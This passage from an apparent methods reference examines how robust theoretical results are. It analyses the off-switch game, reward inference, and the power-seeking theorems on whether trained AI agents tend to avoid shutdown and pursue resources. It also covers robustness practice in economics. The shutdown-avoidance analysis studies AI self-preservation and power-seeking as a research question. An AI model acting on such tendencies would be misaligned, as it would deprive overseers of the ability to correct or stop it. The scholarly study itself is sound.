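An author who can't calculate the breakpoint or prove a useful bound has to use simulation. A *relaxation experiment* is a simulation that violates an assumption by increasing amounts and records when the conclusion fails. The off-switch game doesn't need one because its answers are known exactly, but comparing an experiment's results with those answers shows how such experiments can mislead.

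An author should fix the range of violations before seeing any results. If Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, an experiment that tests error rates from 0 to 1% will show no failures, while one that continues to 5% will show failures across most of its range. An author who chose the range afterwards could report either result. The range should be based on evidence of how often people err, and should extend beyond the likely rates. The step size also matters, because testing at 0%, 5% and 10% would show only that the breakpoint lies below 5%.

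The author also has to define failure in advance and run enough trials to detect it. At an error rate of 1%, Rob's true advantage from asking is 0.09, but the outcome of a single game varies far more than that. It takes about 13,600 simulated games for the advantage to be twice its standard error. With only a few hundred games, a simulation could easily put the breakpoint in the wrong place.

**Sampling environments.** Two hotel beliefs can't show how common a breakpoint of 1.2% is. A better experiment draws many environments from a stated distribution. Suppose Rob's belief always has a width of 100 and its lower end is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 0. If the lower end is −a, the breakpoint is the smaller of a² and (100 − a)², divided by their sum. The share of games in which Rob should defer then follows without simulation:

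| Alice's error rate | Deferring is best | Acting without asking is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 82% | 9% |
| 5% | 63% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 21% | 40% |

In the remaining games, Rob should switch himself off. The first few errors reduce deference the most, since at an error rate of 1% deferring is already no longer best in almost a fifth of the games. These shares depend on the distribution as much as on the theorem. If the sample contained only confident robots, with a lower end between −20 and 0, deferring would be best in 7% of games at an error rate of 5%. A paper that reports a share of environments has to explain how the environments were drawn and why they resemble the cases of interest.

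Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, sampled environments in this way. They generated random decision problems, simulated people with various biases, and compared a system that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed a logistic human. Wrongly assuming a logistic human worsened the system's estimates of what people wanted far more than the differences between biases did. They calculated error bars by resampling whole environments, which is appropriate when the claim is meant to cover environments outside the sample.

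**Varying assumptions together.** Violations that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Suppose Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, Alice makes mistakes at a fixed rate, and asking her also has a cost. His advantage from asking is then 0.5 minus 41 times the error rate minus the cost:

| Error rate | Asking costs 0 | Asking costs 0.2 | Asking costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
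| 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.31 |

Rob still defers if Alice errs 1% of the time, or if asking reduces the payoff by 0.4, but if both are true, he books without asking. An author who varied one assumption at a time would find both violations acceptable and miss this failure. Plotting the region where the conclusion holds, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did for σ and β, would reveal it. With many assumptions, a full grid becomes too large, and the author has to choose the pairs most likely to fail together. For example, a tired user may both err more and mind being asked.

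### Reward inference under a wrong human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, used both proofs and experiments to study reward inference. In reward inference, a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, using a model of how people act on their wants. The model is never exactly right, so they asked how far the inferred wants can be from the true ones when the model is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

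Their first theorem is discouraging. For any problem with continuous actions, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible human whose behaviour is within that divergence of the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof changes the human's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. These intervals are too narrow to affect the divergence much, but they contain every action the system has observed.

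The second theorem excludes such humans with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made some action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the model's average divergence from the human, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour can violate it. In a small navigation problem, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

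For their experiments, they built three gridworlds, which are maps of 8 by 4 squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. Each had a goal with a reward of 3 and a waypoint with a reward of 1, and the waypoint's position differed between maps. The agent had a 30% chance of moving in a direction other than the one it chose. The simulated human understood the map correctly at first. They then made it underestimate the chance of a wrong move, or give too little weight to later rewards, by increasing amounts. They also ran a harder test on three versions of the video game Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in different places. In that test, the simulated pilot either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

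In every setting, the error in the inferred reward grew as the model diverged from the human, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the system's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model did, and small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

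The experiments' measured curves are much more informative than the second theorem, whose constants are very large, but they apply only to the biases and maps tested. Another result in the paper bounds the divergence caused by a false belief about movement. With the gridworlds' five moves, reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98, this bound multiplies the error in that belief by at least 75,000, so an error of 0.01 could mean a divergence of 750. The possible rewards in the experiment ran only from 1 to 4, so the squared error in the reward can't exceed 9, and with a divergence of 750 the theorem would add nothing unless c were above about 167.

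As a relaxation experiment, the design has gaps that a new study could fill. Hong and colleagues built their environments by hand instead of sampling them, and increased one bias at a time. They also set no level of reward error that would count as failure, so their curves have no breakpoint. They measured the distance between rewards instead of the harm done because a system may later use the inferred reward in surroundings nobody has specified, and some surroundings would magnify a small error. A study of a particular use could define failure as the point where the inferred reward leads the system to a different choice, such as stopping at the waypoint when the person wanted the goal.

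## Proving a result again from weaker assumptions: the power-seeking theorems

Besides weakening an assumption by degrees, an author can replace it with a more general condition and prove the result again, as researchers have done with the power-seeking theorems. These theorems concern *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, because those means help with so many goals. If this is right, an AI system might resist being switched off, whatever its task.

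Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the first of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly the reward it could collect from then on, averaged over a range of possible goals. As before, calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

### Counting reward functions

The 2021 theorems apply to finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and an agent that always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives every state a number. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent behaves optimally, meaning no other way of acting would earn it more reward.

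For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or walk down a corridor and then settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so its brief time in the corridor does not affect that average. The three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
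| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six orders. The proof swaps rewards between states. If switching off is optimal, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes the kitchen optimal, and swapping those of the off state and the garden makes the garden optimal. Each order in which switching off is optimal therefore corresponds to two in which staying on is optimal.

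Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of count. They take any reward function, list every version of it that results from permuting its rewards among the states, and require that at least as many versions favour the first choice as favour the second. This must hold for every starting reward function. The count weights every version equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely in practice.

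The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment. Swapping pairs of states must turn the long-run outcomes available after one choice into part of the larger set available after the other. In the example, swapping "off" with "kitchen" does this. Shutdown often meets the condition because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown when they could settle in several other states instead. They warn that irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry.

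How much the robot discounts later rewards also matters. Suppose it multiplies rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and the corridor always has zero reward. The robot reaches the kitchen or garden one step later than it would reach the off state, so their rewards count for γ times as much. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, staying on is optimal in four of the six orders if γ is above 0.5, but in only two if γ is below 0.5. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the threshold is 0.9. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that they call hard to satisfy.

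The title *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* combines two claims, that an action is optimal for most reward functions and that it increases the agent's power, but one can be true without the other. Its appendix gives an environment where one action leads to a state with access to three final states, and another leads to a state with access to only two. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time. Turner had earlier corrected his own account of the link between power and optimal behaviour. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that one relationship he had proved was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

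### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Trained AI systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality by identifying what the swaps in the proof required, which was only that exchanging rewards could redirect the agent's decision.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes A to another set B if some permutation of its parameters, applied to any setting under which the rule favours A, makes it favour B. The parameters may be rewards, but they can be anything that steers the decision. If n different permutations do this, never produce the same setting twice and never leave the set of allowed settings, then for every setting θ

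number of permutations of θ that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

In the robot example, n is 2. This also strengthens the 2021 result, which guaranteed only that at least as many orders favoured staying on as did not.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that many decision rules qualify if they depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. The table shows the results of applying some of these rules to the robot's six reward orders.

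| Decision rule | Staying on is likelier | Switching off is likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose better outcomes with higher probability (Boltzmann rule) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch off | 0 | 6 | 0 |

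The last rule is not retargetable, because changing the rewards does not affect it. The fourth rule is a form of satisficing, in which an agent accepts any option that is good enough. According to a caption in the paper, two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under satisficing, but the paper's own numbers, like those above, give one-third. The theorem still holds because no permutation favours death and the formula ignores ties.

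The fifth rule shows how little the theorem depends on the agent's goals. A robot that ignores rewards and picks a final state at random stays on two times out of three, because two of the three final states require staying on. If it instead picked its first move at random, it would switch off half the time, however many rooms lay beyond the corridor. Turner and Tadepalli therefore distinguish retargetability over final outcomes from retargetability over immediate actions, and consider the second less concerning.

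An agent must also be capable enough for a change of rewards to redirect it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so placing a reward elsewhere cannot get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that real-world agents trained with them will then tend to seek power, but the theorem establishes neither claim.

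### Goals that fit the training data

A count over all permutations includes many goals that training would have eliminated. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) restrict the count to the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used.

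Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Training is therefore consistent with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end. If the coin is then moved, an agent with the goal of reaching the end ignores the coin and runs to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of the unfamiliar states ahead, so permuting those rewards produces another goal that fits the training data. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states to which it can keep returning, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead it to avoid shutdown. For n = 9, that is at least 90%.

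Their paper closes with a list of simplifying assumptions that they would like others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

The last assumption implies that the agent never experienced this shutdown state in training, so the theorem would not cover an agent that developers had trained to shut down when asked. The proof also uses an unlisted assumption, that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new state. Turner and Tadepalli had removed the optimality assumption from their theorem.

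The ban on negative rewards is essential. Suppose a robot can shut down or settle immediately in the kitchen or the garden, the three rewards are −1, −2 and −3 in some order, and γ is 0.9. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so shutting down yields at least −3. Staying on yields at most −1 at every step, for a discounted total of at most −10. Shutting down is therefore optimal in all six orders. This is a counterexample under weakened assumptions, since it violates only the ban on negative rewards. Turner and colleagues' model avoids the problem because a robot that is off keeps collecting the off state's reward, so subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which choice is optimal.

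### The assumption that critics dispute

Comparing the three theorems shows which assumptions the later work removed.

| Assumption | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves optimally | Yes | No | Yes, for its learned goal |
| The agent sees the full state | Yes | No | Yes |
| The environment is finite | Yes | Not in the general theorem | Yes |
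| Swapping rewards can redirect the agent towards staying on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All permutations have equal weight | Yes | Yes | Yes, among goals that fit training |

All three still use equal weighting. This doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it matters if someone treats the count as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown, because designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

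An author could relax this assumption by a measured amount. Suppose there are n final states besides "off", and each order that ranks "off" highest is w times as likely as each order that doesn't. The robot then switches off with probability w/(w + n), so staying on is likelier only if w is less than n. The breakpoint is w = n, which is 2 in the example and 1,000 if there are 1,000 other final states. The conclusion can fail even when n is large, because a designer doesn't have to overcome each alternative separately. One rule that ranks shutdown on request above everything else could make w very large. If training never addresses shutdown, w might stay close to 1, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar study.

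In an online discussion involving Elstner, one participant made the related objection that the theorems only show what happens when someone selects from an ensemble of agents, not that a particular agent will probably seek power. The reply was that this is true of Turner's work, but that Krakovna's applies more directly to individual trained agents. It does so only if training is equally likely to select any of the goals that fit its data.

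In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) examines what follows if an agent's basic desires *are* random. He is responding to Nick Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence that creating superintelligence would by default result in existential catastrophe. Gallow finds that rational choice still introduces biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. Even a small change in the odds would count as such a bias, so finding these biases is far from showing that catastrophe is the default result.

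In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents will therefore probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the second is much harder to establish because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. To predict catastrophe, a theorist would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point with nation-states, which seek power but may still care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

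The theorems partly answer the point about several goals, because a reward function ranks whole outcomes and so can already include every trade-off between an agent's goals. But a reward function that heavily penalizes harming people is then only one of many permutations, most of which attach that penalty to something else. Thorstad's objection therefore again raises the question of which reward functions are likely.

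Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that it may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without information about its goals. For example, if one door leads to the kitchen and garden and another to a workshop and garage, neither gives every agent more power. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A simple case suggests why. An option that keeps every outcome of the others available is at least as good for *any* goal, provided that keeping them available has no downside. Showing this doesn't require counting permutations, but it doesn't establish that the option is better.

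### Turner's later assessment

Turner later rejected a different assumption, that AI systems are reward maximizers. On 16 May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post in which he had presented the early theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that this mistaken assumption had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

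A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper explains that rewards determine how an algorithm adjusts a neural network during training, but don't ensure that the finished network tries to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those in training. The 2021 paper describes a different limitation, that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. A system can fall short of optimal because it pursues reward poorly or because it doesn't pursue reward at all. Better training would bring it closer to the theorem's agent only in the first case.

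Turner's 2023 note credits the follow-up paper with treating reward functions more realistically. In that paper, a reward function can be merely an input to a training process, and the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. The theorem then depends on whether changing the input redirects the agent's behaviour in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it does for some simple rules and argue informally that it does for larger systems. The generalization therefore partly answers Turner's objection, but it does not address equal weighting. An author who generalizes a theorem should check the new assumptions against the published objections, since removing an assumption that nobody defended may leave the main dispute unchanged.

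Turner's 2023 note is almost a *fragility statement*, a sentence that names an assumption, the violation and how the conclusion then fails. It identifies the assumption about reward and rejects it as unrealistic, but doesn't explain how this affects the conclusion. A fuller version might read: "If a trained agent does not choose its actions to maximize a reward function, we cannot infer how likely it is to avoid shutdown from the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal." This leaves open whether such an agent would resist shutdown for some other reason. The note appeared about three and a half years after the first version of the paper, after other researchers had built on the theorems.

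## What economics expects of empirical and theoretical papers

Economists have had longer than alignment theorists to develop ways to find doubtful assumptions like the one Turner identified, and they use the word "robustness" for two of them. In empirical papers, they run *robustness checks*, re-estimating an effect after changing part of the analysis, such as the control variables or the sample. In theoretical papers, they derive a conclusion again from different assumptions. The theoretical practice is the closer comparison for alignment theory, since the off-switch theorem doesn't rely on data. But researchers have measured how well empirical robustness checks work, and theorists could repeat some of the checks' failures. As before, calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

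### Estimating an effect again

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a training programme raises wages. She runs a regression, which compares the wages of people who did and didn't take the training while holding other recorded characteristics fixed. Her answer may depend on which characteristics she includes, and more than one list may be reasonable. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer complained that researchers ran many regressions and reported the few they liked. He wanted them to report how widely the estimate varied across all the lists that someone might defend. His main example was the effect of executions on murder rates in US states. Depending on which variables a reader considered doubtful, the estimates could range from executions deterring murder to executions encouraging it.

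Leamer's *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help* (1985) proposes choosing a neighbourhood of alternative assumptions and working out the range of conclusions they lead to. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to be credible and the range narrow enough to be useful. Adding alternatives never narrows the range, so an author can always get a narrow range by considering very few of them, for example by testing the off-switch theorem only at error rates below 1%.

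*Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) presents a way to display such a range. A researcher lists every defensible combination of choices, estimates the effect under each, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. Marks below each estimate show which choices produced it. Readers can see, for example, that all the small estimates come from one way of measuring wages. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of choices, and five choices with four options each already give 1,024 regressions.

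Robustness checks are now routine in empirical economics. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) surveyed the 56 papers that one applied economics journal published in 2023 and found that 52 explicitly reported such checks. Authors often say only that the results are "qualitatively similar". Prallon proposes a number instead, the *robustness radius*. It is the smallest distance b for which the data can't reject the claim that every check, if run on unlimited data, would give a result within b of the main result.

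The radius is the lower end of a confidence interval, so noisy checks can make it small. A small radius is therefore reassuring only if the checks are precise. For example, if a single check differs from the main estimate by 5 and the standard error of that difference is 1, the radius is a little over 3. With the same difference and a standard error of 4, the radius is zero.

Even a precise and stable estimate can be wrong. Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, found that the common practice of adding or removing variables to see whether an estimate moves gives "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the regression has captured the causal effect. In the training example, suppose ambitious people are more likely to take the course and would have earned more without it, but nobody recorded ambition. The estimate is then too high, and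 adding people's height to the regression won't change it.

Adding a variable can also change an estimate that was right. If training raises wages partly by getting people promoted, holding job titles fixed removes that part of the effect and lowers the estimate. Chen and Pearl (2015) warn in *Exogeneity and Robustness* that some added variables cause false alarms of this kind. A check is informative only if the economist has a reason to expect the estimate to stay the same when her analysis is right and to change when it is wrong. Adding height to the wage regression is therefore uninformative, and so is dropping the correct-prior assumption from the off-switch result, because the proof never used that assumption.

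### When other researchers choose the checks

Authors who choose their own checks may choose ones they expect to pass. The Institute for Replication, which recruits researchers to rerun published studies, lets outsiders choose the checks. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 110 articles from leading journals, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. Each team tried to reproduce the published numbers from the original data and code, then varied the analysis in ways it thought reasonable. The teams reproduced about 85% of the published claims.

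Economists conventionally call an estimate statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Of the originally significant estimates, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The rate was 78% when the teams changed the control variables, 64% when they changed the sample and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome, although this last figure comes from only 96 reanalyses. Authors who vary only their controls are therefore likely to report more robust results than authors who also redefine the outcome.

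The effect sizes look better. Brodeur and colleagues found that the median reanalysis produced an effect 99% as large as the published one. But they also found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, which suggests that some checks passed because the teams running them missed the weak points. The figures may not apply to economics as a whole, because all the journals required authors to share data and the teams mostly chose their articles from short lists.

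A smaller project reached a less favourable result. In *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reanalysed 17 non-experimental papers from this leading journal. On average, 46% of their robustness tests were significant. They later had two independent experts review each report, and counted only tests the experts rated at least as valid as the original analysis. The average rose to 51%, with individual papers ranging from 0% to 93%, according to the revised abstract quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2025). The economists surveyed overestimated robustness in general but could predict which papers were most robust.

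Researchers can also give the same data and question to several analysts who work separately. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for 100 studies from fields including economics, psychology and sociology. At least five analysts examined one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses in total. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of these, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

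How robust the 100 claims look depends on how much agreement a reader demands. Aczel and colleagues found that every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34% of the claims, and more than half agreed for 80%. For effect sizes, they preregistered a strict test that counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses passed, and 57% passed with a tolerance four times as wide. If the team had chosen the tolerance after seeing the results, it could have made the same studies look much more or much less robust.

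### Failed checks that nobody reports

In 2017, Andrew Gelman's statistics blog published a question from Diomides Mavroyiannis, a doctoral student in economics. He had often heard speakers mention that their results survived a robustness check, but never that their results had failed one, and he asked whether this was suspicious.

*Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2024) measures selective reporting for one kind of check, the placebo test. In a placebo test, economists look for an effect where there should be none, for example in the years before a policy began. Finding none supports their method. Even if there is truly no effect, 5% of these tests should be significant by chance, half of them in the same direction as the main result. Fewer than that would mean that some failed tests went unreported.

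Dreber and colleagues followed a preregistered plan to collect the placebo tests from 377 papers in 11 leading journals. On average, 1.29% of a paper's tests were significant in the same direction as its main result, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. Roughly half of the expected failures were therefore missing, and probably more, since some of the methods must have been flawed and should have failed more often. We can't tell from this count whether authors left out failed tests or abandoned papers because of them. Selection also affects main results. In *Selective and (mis)leading economics journals*, Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024) examined 22,281 estimates from 31 leading journals and concluded that 26% of reported results had gone through some selection for significance.

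### Showing that each assumption is needed

Economic theorists have no estimates to recompute, so their customs concern how to state assumptions and show their effects. William Thomson advises authors in *The Young Person's Guide to Writing Economic Theory* (1999) to introduce assumptions in order of decreasing plausibility, so that readers can see how much follows from the plausible ones before they reach the doubtful ones. In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty about U would come early in this order, and the human's perfect rationality near the end. Thomson also recommends illustrating a new definition with examples that satisfy it and examples that don't.

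Theorists who work with axioms also have a custom of proving that the axioms are independent, by the method described earlier for three conditions on Alice's answers. A classic case is *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) by the mathematician John Nash. Two people can gain from an agreement, and each gains nothing if they fail to agree. Nash looked for a rule that would pick an agreement in every such situation, and imposed four conditions:

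- **Efficiency:** No available agreement gives both people more.
- **Symmetry:** If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- **Scale:** Measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change the agreement.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** Removing agreements that the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. Each rule in the following table fails exactly one condition, assuming that either person can always accept less.

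| Rule | The condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Never agree | Efficiency |
| Give the first person as much as possible | Symmetry |
| Give both the largest equal gain available | Scale |
| Give both the same fraction of the most each could have gained | Irrelevant alternatives |

Each example is a rule that meets three of Nash's conditions but not the remaining one. It shows that the remaining condition doesn't follow from the other three, and that without it Nash's rule would not be the only one possible. In a uniqueness theorem like this, proving that a condition is independent of the others also proves that the theorem needs it. Most alignment theorems instead conclude that an agent does something, such as deferring. For these, an independence proof is not enough, and the author also needs a counterexample showing that the conclusion can fail under weakened assumptions.

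Such examples also don't measure how much of an assumption is necessary. The table shows that Nash's result fails without symmetry, but not whether a slight departure from symmetry would change the agreement a little or a lot.

### An auction that doesn't depend on beliefs

A designer can sometimes change the system so that the result no longer depends on a doubtful assumption. In economics, *mechanism design* is the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. In 1987, Robert Wilson criticized the field for relying on assumptions about what participants believe about one another. *Robust mechanism design* is the search for rules that achieve the desired outcome even if the designer doesn't know those beliefs.

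Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whichever of two bidders values it more. Ann values it at 60 and Ben at 50. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. If both think the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each does best to bid half their own value, provided the other does too. Ann then bids 30, Ben bids 25, and the painting goes to Ann.

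Now suppose Ann is convinced that Ben's value is at most 40 and that he will bid half of it. She bids 20, expecting that to be enough. Ben still bids 25 and wins, although he values the painting less. The auction gave the right result earlier only because the bidders held matching beliefs, which the seller cannot check.

The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a different payment rule removes the problem. If the higher bidder pays the *other* person's bid, each bidder does best to bid exactly what the painting is worth to them. Ann's bid then affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding above 60 would change the outcome only if Ben bid more than 60, and she would then pay more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding below 60 could only make her lose the painting when she could have bought it for less than it is worth to her. This reasoning holds whatever Ann believes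 about Ben. She bids 60, Ben bids 50, and Ann wins and pays 50.

The result still assumes, among other things, that Ann and Ben haven't agreed in advance that Ben will bid nothing, and that Ann knows what the painting is worth to her. A seller who wants the most revenue also needs information about the bidders' values. If those values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best minimum price is 50, but if they only go up to 40, the painting will never sell at that price. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) studies when a designer can achieve a goal whatever the participants believe. In some settings, such a designer can achieve every goal that a designer who knew their beliefs could, but in others some of those goals become impossible.

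If Alice is perfectly rational, the off-switch theorem resembles Vickrey's auction, because asking her is best whatever Rob believes about the hotel. If she can make mistakes, it resembles the first auction, because Rob's choice depends on a belief that the designer may not know.

A mechanism designer might respond by changing Rob's payoffs. Suppose Alice misjudges any given action at most 5% of the time, and every action is worth between −100 and 100 to her. Her mistakes then lower her payoff by at most 5 on average. If the designer gives Rob a bonus of 5 utility for asking, asking is a best choice whatever he believes. With a smaller bonus, Rob would go ahead without asking if he were certain that an action was worth 100.

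The designer no longer needs to know Rob's belief, but now needs reliable limits on Alice's error rate and on the stakes, and a way to build a robot that values the bonus as intended. Asking more often can also be bad for Alice. If a hotel's value is in fact spread between −10 and 90 and she errs 5% of the time, she does 1.55 worse on average when Rob asks than when he books. The designer has to decide whether control over a badly mistaken robot is worth that loss.

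### Economic geography and the work of many papers

Economists usually don't test all of a theoretical model's assumptions in the paper that introduces it. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that they do this work collectively. One economist publishes a model, and others derive its result again with some assumptions changed. A result that follows from several sets of assumptions has *derivational robustness*.

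Kuorikoski and colleagues sort assumptions by the job they do in the model:

- *Substantial assumptions* describe the causes that the model is about. The theorist hopes they are true.
- *Galilean assumptions* remove other causes, which the theorist knows or suspects to matter in reality.
- *Tractability assumptions* make the mathematics manageable. The theorist hopes that their falsehood doesn't affect the result.

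Their main example is a model that Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry gathers in some regions and not in others. It has two identical regions, and factory workers can move between them but farm workers can't. A factory's cost per unit falls as it grows, and shipping goods between regions costs money. A new factory attracts workers, who are also customers, and this draws in more factories. Competition between factories and demand from farm workers in the other region push industry to spread out. Krugman found that industry concentrates in one region when large factories have a big cost advantage, firms have a lot of power over prices and shipping is cheap.

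To solve the model, Krugman assumed particular formulas for consumers' preferences and for production. He also assumed that part of every shipment "melts" on the way like an iceberg, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry. Critics suspected that his conclusion depended on these assumptions. In 2002, Ottaviano and others used a different formula for preferences and linear shipping costs, and the main results still held. They also held when other economists changed the production formula. None of the replacements was clearly more realistic than the original, but they were false in different ways, which makes it less likely that any one false assumption had produced the result.

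Krugman's result no longer held when Ottaviano and Thisse (2004) relaxed his Galilean assumption that farm goods cost nothing to ship. If shipping them is expensive enough, food costs more in an industrial region that has to import it, and industry stays spread out. Kuorikoski and colleagues read this as the discovery of a further cause rather than a refutation, because Krugman's mechanism still operates when that cause is absent. This is a fair account of the mechanism, but Krugman's prediction would still mislead a planner in a region where food is expensive to ship.

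The off-switch literature has developed in a similar way. Wängberg and colleagues replaced two tractability assumptions, the bell curve and the logistic rule. Garber and colleagues relaxed a substantial assumption, that the human knows everything relevant about the action. The assumption that asking the human has no downside is Galilean.

Spreading the work over many papers can be slow. Eleven years passed between Krugman's paper and the first of these replacements for his formulas. Later papers may also keep an assumption that everyone overlooks. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite the philosopher William Wimsatt, who argued that a hidden shared assumption was the only reason many evolutionary models showed no effect from selection between groups. The power-seeking theorems carry the same risk, since all three versions weight permutations equally. Philosophers also dispute whether agreement between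 models is evidence about the world.

### Assumptions that escape scrutiny

According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, economics journals take a complaint about an unrealistic assumption seriously only if the critic builds an alternative model and shows whether the conclusion changes. This discourages idle objections, but it also means a model can stay influential for years because nobody has built a replacement.

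In *Chameleons*, a paper first circulated in 2014, the finance theorist Paul Pfleiderer criticized models whose assumptions have little connection to reality but whose conclusions people still apply to real decisions. He called these models *chameleons*. When someone attacks the assumptions, defenders reply that the model is only for exploring an idea, then go back to using it as a guide to policy. Pfleiderer also objected to "theoretical cherry picking", which is choosing assumptions because they yield a conclusion the theorist already wants.

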